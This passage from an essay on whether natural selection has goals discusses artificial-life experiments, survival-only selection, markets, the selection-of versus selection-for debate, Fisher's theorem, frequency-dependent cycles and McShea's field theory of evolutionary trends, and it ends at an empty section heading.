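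A parasite with no hosts nearby leaves no offspring, however well its own code works. Part of the criterion therefore came from the other programs in the memory, and changed as they did. Hosts immune to the parasites then spread. According to the archive of the arts festival Ars Electronica, tens of thousands of self-copying genotypes, in many hundreds of sizes, evolved from the one ancestor.

Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had predefined nothing else "except for the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in". That exception covers a lot, including the pattern-matching jumps he designed and the mild preference he built into the reaper's treatment of errors. He had set no task, but the criterion followed from the rules he did set and whatever programs happened to be present.

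### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray also wrote the ancestor. He later recalled that Steen Rasmussen, who was running similar experiments at Los Alamos, wanted self-copying to appear without anyone putting it there. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues got this to happen reliably in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a tiny programming language they call BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands. In each round, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program and cuts the result in half. The code and data share the same memory, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system never adds, deletes or scores programs.

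In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. When the experimenters planted one hand-written copier in the soup, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. Without a planted copier, only 3 of 1,000 runs of that length ended in a takeover, so copiers were very rarely there from the start. When the experimenters turned off random mutation and fixed the pairings in advance, about half of the runs still produced a takeover. They concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

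Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. The 2024 experiments could detect a copier only after it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises individual copiers by running a program through five generations with random partners and checking how much of it survives. They then counted how many programs each method went through before the first copier turned up:

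| Method | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Drawing 64 random bytes | 29 million |
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Drawing random bytes, with half of them commands | 450,000 |

Running the soup works better than a purely random draw for finding a copier, but a random draw with more commands in it beats the soup by a factor of ten. Choosing that mixture takes some knowledge of the language, so the comparison slightly favours the random method. Still, pairing programs up doesn't seem to be an unusually good way to find a copier.

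However, copiers can spread only if programs are paired, because programs that never meet can't overwrite each other. Knierim and colleagues also kept fragments in the soup from joining into longer and longer copied strings. Copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over.

The first copier therefore arises mostly by chance. Once it exists, programs differ in how well they overwrite their partners, and that difference determines what the soup will contain. Nobody wrote this criterion. It arises because running code can change its partner and the soup has a fixed number of places.

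The experimenters chose both those features and the language. The 2024 team also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw no copiers after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier they managed to write by hand was 60 bytes long. None arose even in a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) likewise points out that BFF's interpreter, the part that gives each command its meaning, stays fixed.

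### A written criterion on top of an unwritten one

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) put a task back into the soup but still left copying to chance. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to calculate. If a program got three sample answers right, its chance of running with a partner rose from 0.3 to as much as 1, minus a penalty for the number of steps it had used. This was the only reward, so a program that could calculate but not copy itself was still liable to be overwritten by one that could copy itself.

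The first copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying. They had no room left for arithmetic, so the number of solved polynomials fell as these copiers took over. Later a copier appeared that needed only a few bytes, and the number of solved polynomials recovered and kept growing.

The compact copier also replaced the earlier one when the experimenters stopped rewarding correct answers, though it took longer. Mutations disable it less often, which is an advantage with or without the reward. When the experimenters deleted the instructions this copier relied on, a different compact copier took over, but it did so consistently only when they rewarded correct answers. So a preset task can speed up or even decide the outcome, as long as the programs that perform it can also copy themselves.

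The lesson of Avida's 0 out of 50 also held in this experiment. When Cicala and colleagues gave a whole population a single polynomial, they got solutions to at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't help. Populations solved the harder polynomials only when their grids worked on different tasks and exchanged a little material, with about 5% of partners drawn from the whole population.

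The four systems differ in what the experimenters supplied:

| System | Who wrote the first copier? | Rewarded tasks | What keeps a program's line going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida, as Lenski and colleagues used it | The experimenters | Up to nine logic functions | Copying fast, which rewards make easier |
| Tierra | Ray | None | Getting copied before the reaper comes |
| The BFF soup of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Nobody | None | Overwriting partners |
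| The Z80 soup of Cicala and colleagues | Nobody | 32 polynomials | Overwriting partners, with more chances for correct answers |

### Survival without copying

Copying may not be necessary. Mattiussi and Floreano use two of Darwin's examples of the struggle for existence to distinguish selection from elimination, both of which contribute to natural selection in the broad sense. In selection, as when two dogs compete for food in a famine, the outcome depends on which is better at getting it. In elimination, as when a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, survival doesn't depend on how the plant compares with others. Elimination requires only a test that some things pass and others fail, and those things don't need to have parents or offspring.

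The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has applied this idea to Gaia, James Lovelock's hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth habitable. In 1981 Doolittle objected that natural selection couldn't have produced such regulation, because the Earth has no offspring and doesn't compete with other Earths. He argued in *Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia* (2014) that reproduction may not be necessary. If many planets acquire life and only some of the resulting biospheres happen to stabilise their surroundings, then after a few billion years most of the surviving biospheres will be stabilising ones. The criterion is survival, and physics and chemistry determine what survival requires.

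Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, extend the idea to matter in general. A mineral that forms deep in the Earth can last for ages at the surface because it would need an initial input of energy to turn into something more stable. They call this static persistence and treat it as the most basic kind of selection. Stars and hurricanes instead persist by keeping a process going while material passes through them, and any process that helps such a system last tends to remain. They also propose selection for novelty, which favours systems that keep producing new functions.

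They measure the result by functional information:

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

Here x is some function, Eₓ is how well a configuration performs it, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least that well. If one configuration in a thousand performs the function at least that well, the functional information is about 10 bits. A strand of RNA ten units long can't have more than 20 bits of functional information for any function, because only about a million such strands are possible. Peck and Waxman's log₂(Ω/Q) is the same quantity with fitness as the function.

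Wong and colleagues propose, as a law of nature, that the functional information of a system will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. As evidence, they cite how mineral diversity grew from roughly 20 kinds around ageing stars to more than 5,900 known kinds on Earth.

If the function and the set of possible configurations stay the same, the law amounts to little more than the claim that removing poor performers leaves better ones. Wong and colleagues recognise that a continuing rise in functional information also needs new possibilities or a more demanding test, and the law doesn't guarantee either. They also admit that nobody can currently calculate functional information for most complex evolving systems. Even where it can be calculated, somebody has to choose the function first. A sand dune has one value for resisting the wind and another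 for any other function we might choose, and nothing about the dune determines which function to use.

They do offer a test on Saturn's moon Titan, where sunlight breaks up methane and some of the freed hydrogen seems to vanish at the surface. They suggest that acetylene there may form graphene, a sheet of carbon that holds hydrogen well. The hydrogen could then help to rebuild methane and so sustain the atmosphere that supplies the acetylene. NASA's Dragonfly mission may find out whether the graphene exists. But ordinary chemistry could produce graphene whether or not it sustained anything, so the mission would also need evidence that the cycle runs and that it explains why graphene is there.

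### Can survival alone build anything?

According to Wong and colleagues, the most vocal objections to "mineral evolution" come from biologists who hold that only living things evolve. This is partly a dispute about the word "evolution". A more serious worry is that survival can pick out things that are already good at lasting but can't improve them step by step.

Suppose 1,024 lifeless planets go through ten crises, and each crisis destroys the half of the remaining planets that lack some helpful feature. One planet is left, with all ten features. It looks well adapted, but it got every feature by luck, and selection cannot favour an eleventh because there are no other planets to select from. Organisms avoid this limit because the survivors of each crisis breed, producing a new generation that inherits the useful features.

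Doolittle replies that whatever lasts longer has more time to pick up more features that help it last. That's true, but a planet also has more time to pick up a fatal feature, and the planet has no copies. In a later paper, *Darwinizing Gaia* (2017), he gives a better answer, suggesting that we look at processes such as the nitrogen cycle, which continue while the microbes that carry them out come and go. Such a cycle can lose one participant and gain another, so a single failure need not end it.

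Wong and colleagues have a similar answer for minerals. New minerals often form by altering older ones, so they can build on what has lasted without inheriting anything in the biological sense. Stars likewise have to make helium before they can make carbon. But Wong and colleagues accept that the non-living examples seem bounded, whereas life seems open-ended.

These replies succeed to the extent that they add to survival a fresh supply of variants built from earlier survivors. Reproduction is the most effective known way to supply them, and recruitment and chemical alteration are weaker ways. Where nothing supplies new variants, the objection stands, and survival leaves only the things that happened to last.

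### Markets

Firms, unlike minerals, have aims, but a market may select them by some other criterion. Economists often assume that firms maximise profit, and critics reply that managers rarely know how to. Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), argued that economists could do without the assumption. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with petrol stations on only one of the roads. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where there will still be traffic. An onlooker might well credit the travellers who got through with foresight, even though they chose their road at random.

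Alchian's criterion was positive profit, not maximum profit. A firm that covers its costs can stay in business even if a cleverer firm would have earned more. This is an elimination test in Mattiussi and Floreano's sense, although rivals affect how hard it is to pass. No one has to choose the test, because a firm that keeps losing money eventually can't pay its suppliers. Imitation takes the place of reproduction in markets. Firms copy successful rivals, often imperfectly, and Alchian compared this to heredity.

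Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, that firms that survive competition behave as if they were maximising profit. Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined this claim in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), using a model in which prices change as firms grow and shrink. When firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, selection favours profit maximisers, as Friedman claimed, though the economy as a whole need not become efficient. When firms can also attract outside investment, the claim can fail, because growth then depends on investors' beliefs as well as the firm's earnings.

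Their 2006 paper on investors, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, found a similar condition. If people can trade on every possible outcome and are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. If some outcomes can't be traded on, investors with mistaken beliefs may survive at the expense of better-informed ones, for instance because they are too optimistic about returns and so save more.

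## Whether selection has one definite and consistent goal

A market may reward profit or optimism depending on how people can trade, so its selection criterion is neither obvious nor fixed. The criterion seems simpler in biology, where fitness is the usual candidate for a goal. But such a goal might be indefinite, if nothing determines which of several properties selection favours. It might also be inconsistent, if selection keeps reversing its own results or makes the whole population worse off.

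### Selection of and selection for

*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) describes a child's toy that shows how a mindless process can favour one property over another that always accompanies it. The toy contains a stack of disks, with holes that get smaller from the top disk to the bottom one. It also contains big red balls, medium-sized yellow balls and small green balls. When someone shakes the toy, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

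Every ball at the bottom is both small and green. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls, because green balls reach the bottom more often than others. But there is selection *for* small size only, because a ball's size determines whether it fits through the holes. A small ball painted red would still reach the bottom.

The definitions for living things are similar. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection of a trait when individuals with it have a higher average fitness than individuals without it, and selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. When hearts spread through a population, there was selection of both traits, but presumably selection only for pumping.

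Biologists already had terms for traits that spread without being selected for themselves. In pleiotropy, one gene has two effects, and selection for a useful effect can spread a useless or harmful one. In genetic hitchhiking, a gene spreads because it lies close to a favoured gene on the same chromosome.

Whether a sieve like Sober's toy selects for being small or for being big depends on the user. A cook sieving flour wants the smallest particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober accepts this. He stipulated that the balls were trying to reach the bottom, but he could as easily have said the top. Either way, the toy sorts by size and ignores colour. He adds that nature needs no such stipulation, because there is selection for traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, not for traits that do the opposite.

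### The frog and the black specks

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* was fatal to the theory of natural selection. Frogs that snap at flies are fitter than frogs that don't. But Fodor points out in *Against Darwinism* that if all the small black specks around a pond are flies, a frog that snaps at black specks catches exactly as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies. He asks what could make it true that selection favoured one habit and not the other.

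A breeder's goal is easy to identify. In Fodor's example, Granny grows zinnias to sell on market day, and the ones that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots. She is selecting for price, not roots, because she would keep zinnias with short roots if those sold best. Fodor argues that we can't settle the frog's case in the same way, because natural selection has no intentions.

He developed the argument with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, and Sober sets it out roughly as follows:

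1. If there is selection for catching flies but not for snapping at specks, then certain counterfactuals must be true, meaning claims about what would happen if things were different. For example, fly-catching would still spread if flies and specks came apart.
2. If these counterfactuals are true, then either natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about which traits it selects for.
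3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.
5. So there is never selection for one of two traits that always occur together and not for the other.

In their replies to critics in the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) accept that species evolved from common ancestors. They also accept that there is a fact about which of two linked traits helps an animal to reproduce, and that scientists can discover it by suppressing one trait and leaving the other. But they deny that the theory of natural selection can explain the difference. Selection can't run experiments or look inside an animal. In their view, it can only respond to correlations between traits and fitness, and these correlations are identical if the two traits always occur together.

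When people bred domestic animals for such things as wool and milk, the animals also acquired floppy ears and curly tails. We can ask the breeders which of these traits they wanted, but we can't do the same for wild animals because nobody bred them.

### Causes settle most cases

Philosophers who reviewed the book, including Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, mostly replied that causal facts are enough to make the distinction. Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten*, imagines a species in which skin colour always goes with the colour of some internal part. When a predator spots a badly camouflaged animal and eats it, the animal dies because of its skin colour, not the colour of the internal part. If that is true of one death, it can be true of a thousand, and selection is nothing more than such deaths and the births that go with them, so nothing has to detect which colour mattered.

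Godfrey-Smith also thinks that the argument relies on counterfactuals too early. We first learn how skin colour affects the animals' lives, and then use the counterfactual to summarise what we have learned. We can therefore say what killed these animals without first establishing what would have happened to animals with different insides.

This reply seems right. Thick down can spread without the beetles in the downy-fruit example comparing varieties or telling down from the traits that accompany it. It only matters that down stops a beetle, while an accompanying trait such as leaf shape doesn't. Experiments can reveal this causal difference, as when geneticists knock out one of two linked genes and then the other, but as Sober says, the experimenters are only uncovering causal facts about a mindless process.

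Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that the reply makes the theory circular. If "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", then we can't explain why a trait was selected for by saying it caused reproductive success, any more than we can explain why John is a bachelor by saying he is unmarried. But biologists usually want to explain why a trait is common now, and they do so by citing its effects on earlier generations. That explanation isn't circular, and it could be false, since the trait might have spread by luck or by hitchhiking.

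The premise that there are no laws is also doubtful. Sober offers Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio as a counterexample. Suppose a generation of 20 females and 80 males mate at random and have 160 offspring. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so the females average eight offspring each and the males two. A parent who produced only daughters would therefore average four times as many grandchildren as one who produced the same number of sons. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, selection favours producing daughters whenever males are the majority, and sons whenever females are. This holds for any species that meets the model's conditions, whatever it looks like and wherever it lives.

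Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that general laws of selection would be hopelessly complicated. The law of gravity needs variables only for masses and distances, while a law about fitness would need one for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. That is a reasonable argument against a single law covering all selection, but not against the sex-ratio model, which needs only a few conditions.

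The frog remains a harder case than the heart. A heart's thumping does nothing for the animal, but snapping at black specks is how the frog gets its flies. If we replaced the flies with black pellets, the frog would starve, so the food matters. If we bleached the flies, a frog that responds only to dark specks would also starve, so the darkness matters too. It seems equally correct to say the habit was selected for hitting dark specks, for catching flies or for getting food, because each describes a different stage of the same causal chain.

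Some philosophers want evolutionary history to determine what the frog's visual signals are about, so they need one description to be the correct one. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, calls the difficulty of singling one out the indeterminacy problem. He notes that the usual solution relies on Sober's distinction, and that Goode and Griffiths seriously challenged it. The distinction does exclude effects that contributed nothing, such as the heart's noise, but it can't be used to single out one stage when several contributed.

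Granny wouldn't have this difficulty, because she knows whether she wants money or roots. Nothing determines in advance what would count as success for the frogs if the flies turned white; different frogs would start to do better. Selection therefore has a definite criterion, since some properties affect survival and others don't, but it has no intention that makes one effect the purpose of the others.

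### Fisher's fundamental theorem

We could avoid choosing between specks, flies and food by saying that the goal is fitness, which they all serve. Fisher seemed to give this mathematical support in 1930 with his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can't be negative, the theorem looks like a proof that fitness never falls. For decades many biologists read it as a claim about the mean fitness of a population, but that claim is false in many cases.

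George Price, who developed the Price equation, argued in 1972 that Fisher had meant something narrower, and the mathematician Warren Ewens defended the same reading in 1989. On their account, the theorem gives only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from selection changing how common each gene is, with each gene's average effect on fitness held constant. Fisher attributed the rest to changes in the environment, which for him included crowding and even changes in the other genes that a gene works with.

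The genetic variance is the part of the variance in fitness that we could predict by adding up the average effects of the genes. For variants that copy themselves exactly, this is all of it, and one generation of change is

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E′(Δw)

The left-hand side is the total change in mean fitness. The first term on the right is the variance divided by the mean, which is never negative. This is the rule the downy plants followed. In the second term, Δw is the change in a variant's own fitness from one generation to the next, and E′ averages it using the new generation's shares. The theorem covers only the first term. The second can be negative and can easily be the larger of the two.

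Crowding alone often prevents selection from continuing to raise the average number of offspring. With the fitnesses given earlier, the 300 downy plants would have more than 900,000 descendants after fifty generations, which is more than the field could hold. As it filled up, each plant would leave fewer surviving offspring, until the average was about one. Thick down could keep its whole advantage over thin down while mean fitness fell from 1.1 to 1. Sober makes the general point that selection replaces less fit traits with fitter ones, but this doesn't mean that the average number of offspring keeps rising.

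### A population that selection makes worse off

Crowding is an external limit, but selection can also lower mean fitness through the trait it favours. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose that animals inherit one of the two behaviours, meet in random pairs, and leave as many offspring as their payoff. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so its average payoff is 3x. A defector's is 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, which is always higher by 1 + x. But the average payoff over the whole population is 1 + 3x − x², which falls whenever x falls.

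If we start with 99% cooperators and apply the replicator equation, we get:

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 0.580 | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 0.254 | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 0.029 | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 15 | almost 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

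Selection favours the fitter type in every generation, but the population ends up with a third of its initial payoff. Defectors end up worse off too, because the first few were surrounded by cooperators and had nearly five offspring each, while their descendants have one each.

Fisher's theorem still holds throughout. In the first generation, the variance in payoff is about 0.039. Dividing this by the mean payoff gives 0.013, which is how much the mean would have risen if both types had kept their payoffs. But defectors are now more common, which lowers the payoffs of both types and reduces the mean by 0.020. The net change is a fall of about 0.007.

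In frequency-dependent selection, a variant's fitness depends on how common the variants are. The sex ratio is an example, since daughters have more offspring on average than sons when females are rarer. Selection stops favouring either sex when the numbers are equal. In many species a population with fewer males could produce more young, because one male can father the offspring of many females, but selection would then favour parents who had sons.

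The outcome also depends on who meets whom. Let r be a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. When pairs form at random, r is zero. According to Sober, altruists who bear a cost c to give their partner a benefit b will probably increase exactly when r is greater than c/b. The payoffs in the table don't divide neatly into a cost and a benefit, but they lead to a similar threshold. If r is above one half, cooperators do better than defectors at every value of x, and the mean payoff climbs towards 3. The payoffs for each meeting are the same as before, so they don't determine on their own whether selection favours or opposes the good of the population.

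### Selection that goes round in a circle

In the prisoner's dilemma, selection could still have a goal other than the one we picked. It could be maximising the share of defectors, or each individual's payoff given what the others are doing, since defecting is an individual's best option at every stage. This defence of the idea that selection has a goal fails when no variant is best for long.

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive, hold large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males look like females and sneak matings on orange males' territories, which are too large to guard well. Blue males hold smaller territories and watch their mates closely, which keeps yellow males out. Each colour therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively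 reported in 1996 that the shares of the three colours in a wild population had oscillated over six years. Their model, based on field measurements, had predicted such oscillations.

Made-up numbers can show how this works. Suppose a male leaves two offspring when he competes with his own colour, three against the colour he beats and one against the colour that beats him. If 60% of males are blue and 20% each are orange and yellow, then orange males average 2.4 offspring, blue males 2.0 and yellow males 1.6. In the next generation, orange rises to 24% and yellow drops to 16%. But once orange is common, yellow males have the most rivals they can beat, so yellow starts to spread. When yellow becomes common, blue recovers because it beats yellow.

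The mean is exactly two offspring per male throughout the cycle. In the first generation, Fisher's term adds 0.032 to the mean, and the change in the males' own fitnesses subtracts the same amount. So we can't use mean fitness to predict which way the population will go or to judge whether it has made any progress.

Selection can't always increase any fixed quantity that depends only on the make-up of the population. In the continuous version of the equation, these payoffs take the three shares round a closed loop, back to their starting values. A quantity that always increased would be higher at the end of the loop than at the beginning, although the population would be exactly the same. Real lizard populations don't return to exactly the same numbers, but the colour that selection favours keeps changing in them too.

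Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini mention competition of this kind among the findings that they think reduce the importance of natural selection. Sober disagrees, and he is right, because selection drives the lizards' cycle. The cycle does undermine the idea that selection must lead toward some endpoint.

### Can a general theorem be rescued?

"Selection maximises fitness" can mean that the population's mean fitness goes up, or that individuals end up with the fittest trait available to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up doing what is individually best, but mean fitness falls. Genetics can produce the opposite result, where mean fitness reaches its maximum but many individuals lack the fittest combination of genes. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a. Individuals with one of each have fitness 1, those with two copies of A have 0.9, and those with two copies of a have 0.8.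 With random mating, selection stops changing the mix when two-thirds of the copies are A. Mean fitness is then 0.933, the highest that any mix can reach. But about 56% of individuals still have one of the less fit combinations, because two parents who each carry both versions can have a child with two copies of the same one. The sickle-cell gene is similar where malaria is common, since one copy protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious disease.

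The biologist Alan Grafen has made the most sustained attempt to justify describing organisms as maximisers. In his formal Darwinism project, he proves links between the Price equation, which he uses to describe how gene frequencies change, and a mathematical model that treats an organism as if it were choosing the trait with the highest fitness from a set of possible traits. For example, if every organism has the best possible trait, selection changes no gene frequencies and no new variant can do better. If organisms differ in how close they come to the best trait, selection favours the genes associated with coming closer.

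These links describe either a population that is already at an optimum or what selection is doing at a given moment. They don't imply that a population will reach the optimum or stay there, and the lizards show that it may not.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch surveyed claims of this kind in 2016 and distinguished four varieties of fitness maximisation. He argued that neither the modern reading of Fisher's theorem nor formal Darwinism establishes a biologically significant principle of maximisation. He suggested looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions were met when a particular trait evolved. Okasha reached a similar conclusion in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Wilson reports that Okasha examined Fisher's theorem, Grafen's project and Sewall Wright's picture of populations climbing hills on a fitness landscape, and found that such models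 rely on restrictive assumptions and that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness. Biologists who want to treat organisms as well adapted therefore need evidence from the organisms.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks this misses what is valuable in Fisher's theorem. In his view, the theorem identifies the individual organism as the agent and maximising its fitness as its goal, but doesn't predict perfect adaptation. When relatives interact, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. A group can be treated as an agent only if selection within it is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. Biologists can then predict which trait would best serve the goal and test that prediction, without assuming that any real trait has reached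 its optimum.

Okasha answered that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher, and Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees. Okasha seems right about the theorem. It relates a variance to a partial change in a mean, and someone has to add the idea that the organism wants something. But Gardner's practical argument doesn't depend on the theorem supplying a goal. If imagining an organism with a goal leads to good predictions about sex ratios or foraging, that is a reason to keep imagining it, and also the kind of evidence Okasha asks for.

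Gardner's account makes the goal less definite, because the same behaviour can be assigned to a cell's goal or to the whole body's. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can be described as maximising its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection. The cells of a body are nearly clones, so both descriptions give the same prediction, and Gardner considers them equally valid. This is not a problem if the goal is a tool for prediction, but it would be odd if the goal were real, because we would expect a real goal to belong to something in particular.

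### When selection does behave like a maximiser

The downy plants' mean fitness kept rising because each variety had the same fitness however common it was, the beetles stayed, and offspring matched their parents. With sexual reproduction, mean fitness also never falls if a single gene is involved, mating is random and each combination of the gene's versions has constant fitness. But the fittest type may then be unable to take over, as in the sickle-cell case. When several genes affect fitness together, sexual reproduction can break up good combinations as fast as selection favours them, and mean fitness may fall even in a constant environment.

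The population must also be large enough for differences in fitness to outweigh luck. Since selection can only favour variants that exist, a population may stop at a trait that is better than any small change to it but worse than a more distant alternative. In Wright's landscape, this population is at the top of the nearest hill, which may not be the highest.

A population can still settle into a stable state when selection is frequency-dependent. In the sex-ratio case, selection pushes the numbers of males and females back towards equality whichever sex is more common, so a biologist can predict the result without following every generation. In the prisoner's dilemma with random pairs, the population reliably ends up defecting. In both cases selection leads to a state in which no available alternative would do better, given what everyone else is doing. This state is a kind of optimum for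 individuals, though not for the population.

Sober notes that many models predict that the fittest available trait will take over, and one can use them without believing that selection always optimises. Whether such a model applies depends on the particular species. If beetles attack thin-downed fruit at the same rate whatever the neighbouring plants are like, selection has a steady direction. If the beetles instead learned to look for whichever kind of fruit was most common, rare kinds would do best, and the same field could keep all three varieties indefinitely.

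## Whether evolving lineages pursue ends

As long as beetles attack thin down at a steady rate, the population of downy plants changes as if thick down were its goal. Suppose a fire leaves a population in which 90% of the plants have thin down and 5% have each of the other two kinds. Thick-downed plants still leave the most offspring, so after 33 generations they again make up more than 90% of the population. They would also take over from almost any other starting mix. The population therefore shows persistence and plasticity, the two signs of a goal that Sommerhoff and Nagel looked for, although it only follows the replicator equation.

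Not every population passes this test. In the simple model of the side-blotched lizards, the shares of the three throat colours go round a closed loop. A storm that killed half the orange males would put the population on a different loop, and nothing would bring it back to the first. The plants would also fail if the fire killed every thick-downed plant, because the population would then settle on medium down unless a mutation restored the missing variety.

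### McShea's field theory

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks that lineages often show persistence and plasticity, and that this makes them goal-directed in the same sense as a bacterium swimming towards food. *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) treats these two properties as typical signs of a goal rather than as its definition. McShea argues that in every case we know of, a larger structure produces them by directing a smaller thing that moves within it. He calls that structure a field.

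One of his examples is a sea turtle returning to breed on the beach where it hatched. Young turtles seem to learn the features of the earth's magnetic field around their beach. If a current later drags an adult off course, the field is there too, so the turtle can correct its heading. Its brain must do something complicated with this information, but without the field it would have no information about where the beach is.

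A field in this sense must be physical and act over an area, not just at one point. It must also stay stable for a long time compared with the movements of the thing inside it. It can have gaps, like a line of waypoints leading ships into a harbour. A billiard ball that strikes another is not a field, because the two balls are of similar size and the effect is local.

McShea also gives an engineering argument. If a car had every turn of the wheel programmed in advance and received no signals from outside, the slightest error would ruin the trip. A field surrounds the thing it directs, so it can correct errors wherever they happen. The field also exists in the present, so the future doesn't have to cause anything.

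McShea extends the argument from a bacterium to a lineage by replacing the food gradient with an ecology, meaning all the living and non-living conditions that affect which variants do well. The lineage "moves" when its average traits change. An ecology is physical, is larger than the population inside it, and often changes more slowly than the population evolves. It can also direct many traits at once, such as teeth, metabolism and coat colour. McShea applies the idea to fish evolving in a pond for 100 generations, and to the Earth's microbes becoming more tolerant of oxygen over more than 500 million years.

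He says that all ecological fields meet the stability requirement wherever selection occurs, but the lizards are a counterexample. Much of a male lizard's ecology consists of other males, and their effect on him changes as fast as the mix of colours among them. Frequency-dependent selection can still lead to a stable state, as it does with the sex ratio, but we can't assume that it will.

### The trends McShea excludes

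McShea doesn't count trends as goal-directed if they result from mathematics or logic alone. The variance of a population can't fall below zero, so a population whose members start out nearly identical can only stay that way or become more varied. Similarly, an organism can't have fewer than one type of cell. He excludes the resulting increases because no physical structure sets the limit.

If the first birds were close to the smallest size at which a bird can live, their descendants could only stay small or get bigger, and average size would rise as new species appeared. This could happen even if large birds had no general advantage. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed because selection against tiny birds is a physical boundary.

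He also excludes trends that arise by chance. A lineage's body size might increase because food is plentiful, increase again because of predators, fall in a famine and then rise when the climate cools. No single field directed the overall increase, though it may look persistent.

McShea counts some trends as goal-directed even though selection doesn't drive them. In SARS-CoV-2, mutations replace other RNA letters, especially C, with U more often than chance would predict. U becomes more common until the harm it does balances this bias. McShea's reason for counting this trend is that the chemistry of the letters acts as a field. But the mutations that make a uniform population more varied are also physical, so it is hard to see why biased mutation should count but not the growth of variety.

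His conclusion is also conditional. Biologists have proposed many large-scale trends, for example in complexity and energy use, but have documented only a few, including increases in body size and in the number of levels of organisation within organisms. He claims that most of the others would be goal-directed if they turned out to be real.

### A rail that lost flight twice

McShea's main example is the white-throated rail, a bird that flies in Madagascar but not on Aldabra, an atoll in the Seychelles. In *Repeated evolution of flightlessness in Dryolimnas rails*, Hume and Martill compared fossils from before and after the sea covered the whole atoll, roughly 127,000 years ago. Two wing bones from the older site are almost the same as those of today's flightless Aldabra rail, so the earlier birds had probably lost flight before the flood wiped them out. Part of a leg bone from about 100,000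 years ago has the sturdy build of a ground-living bird. Flying rails must have recolonised the atoll, most likely from Madagascar, and their descendants lost flight too. Hume and Martill think the most important condition was the absence of land predators and competing mammals.

Three bones are little evidence, but the conclusion that flight was lost a second time doesn't depend on the leg bone. The rails on Aldabra today can't fly, and their ancestors must have flown there after the flood.

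The case is better evidence of plasticity than of persistence. McShea says that random variation must often have threatened to take the rails in another direction, and that they kept returning to their course. That is plausible, but the fossils show only where the birds ended up. No lineage recovered from the flood either, because the first flightless population died out and the second evolved anew from flying birds. The case is limited even as evidence of plasticity, because both populations began as the same kind of bird in the same place.

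Other birds have become flightless from more varied starting points. *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails* (2020) reports that flight has disappeared independently in more than 20 families of birds. To know how strong the tendency is, we would also have to count the birds that settled on islands without predators and kept flying. The same paper describes the change as rapid and irreversible. If so, lineages with many different flying ancestors can lose flight, but they can't easily regain it when conditions change.

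### Twelve populations of bacteria

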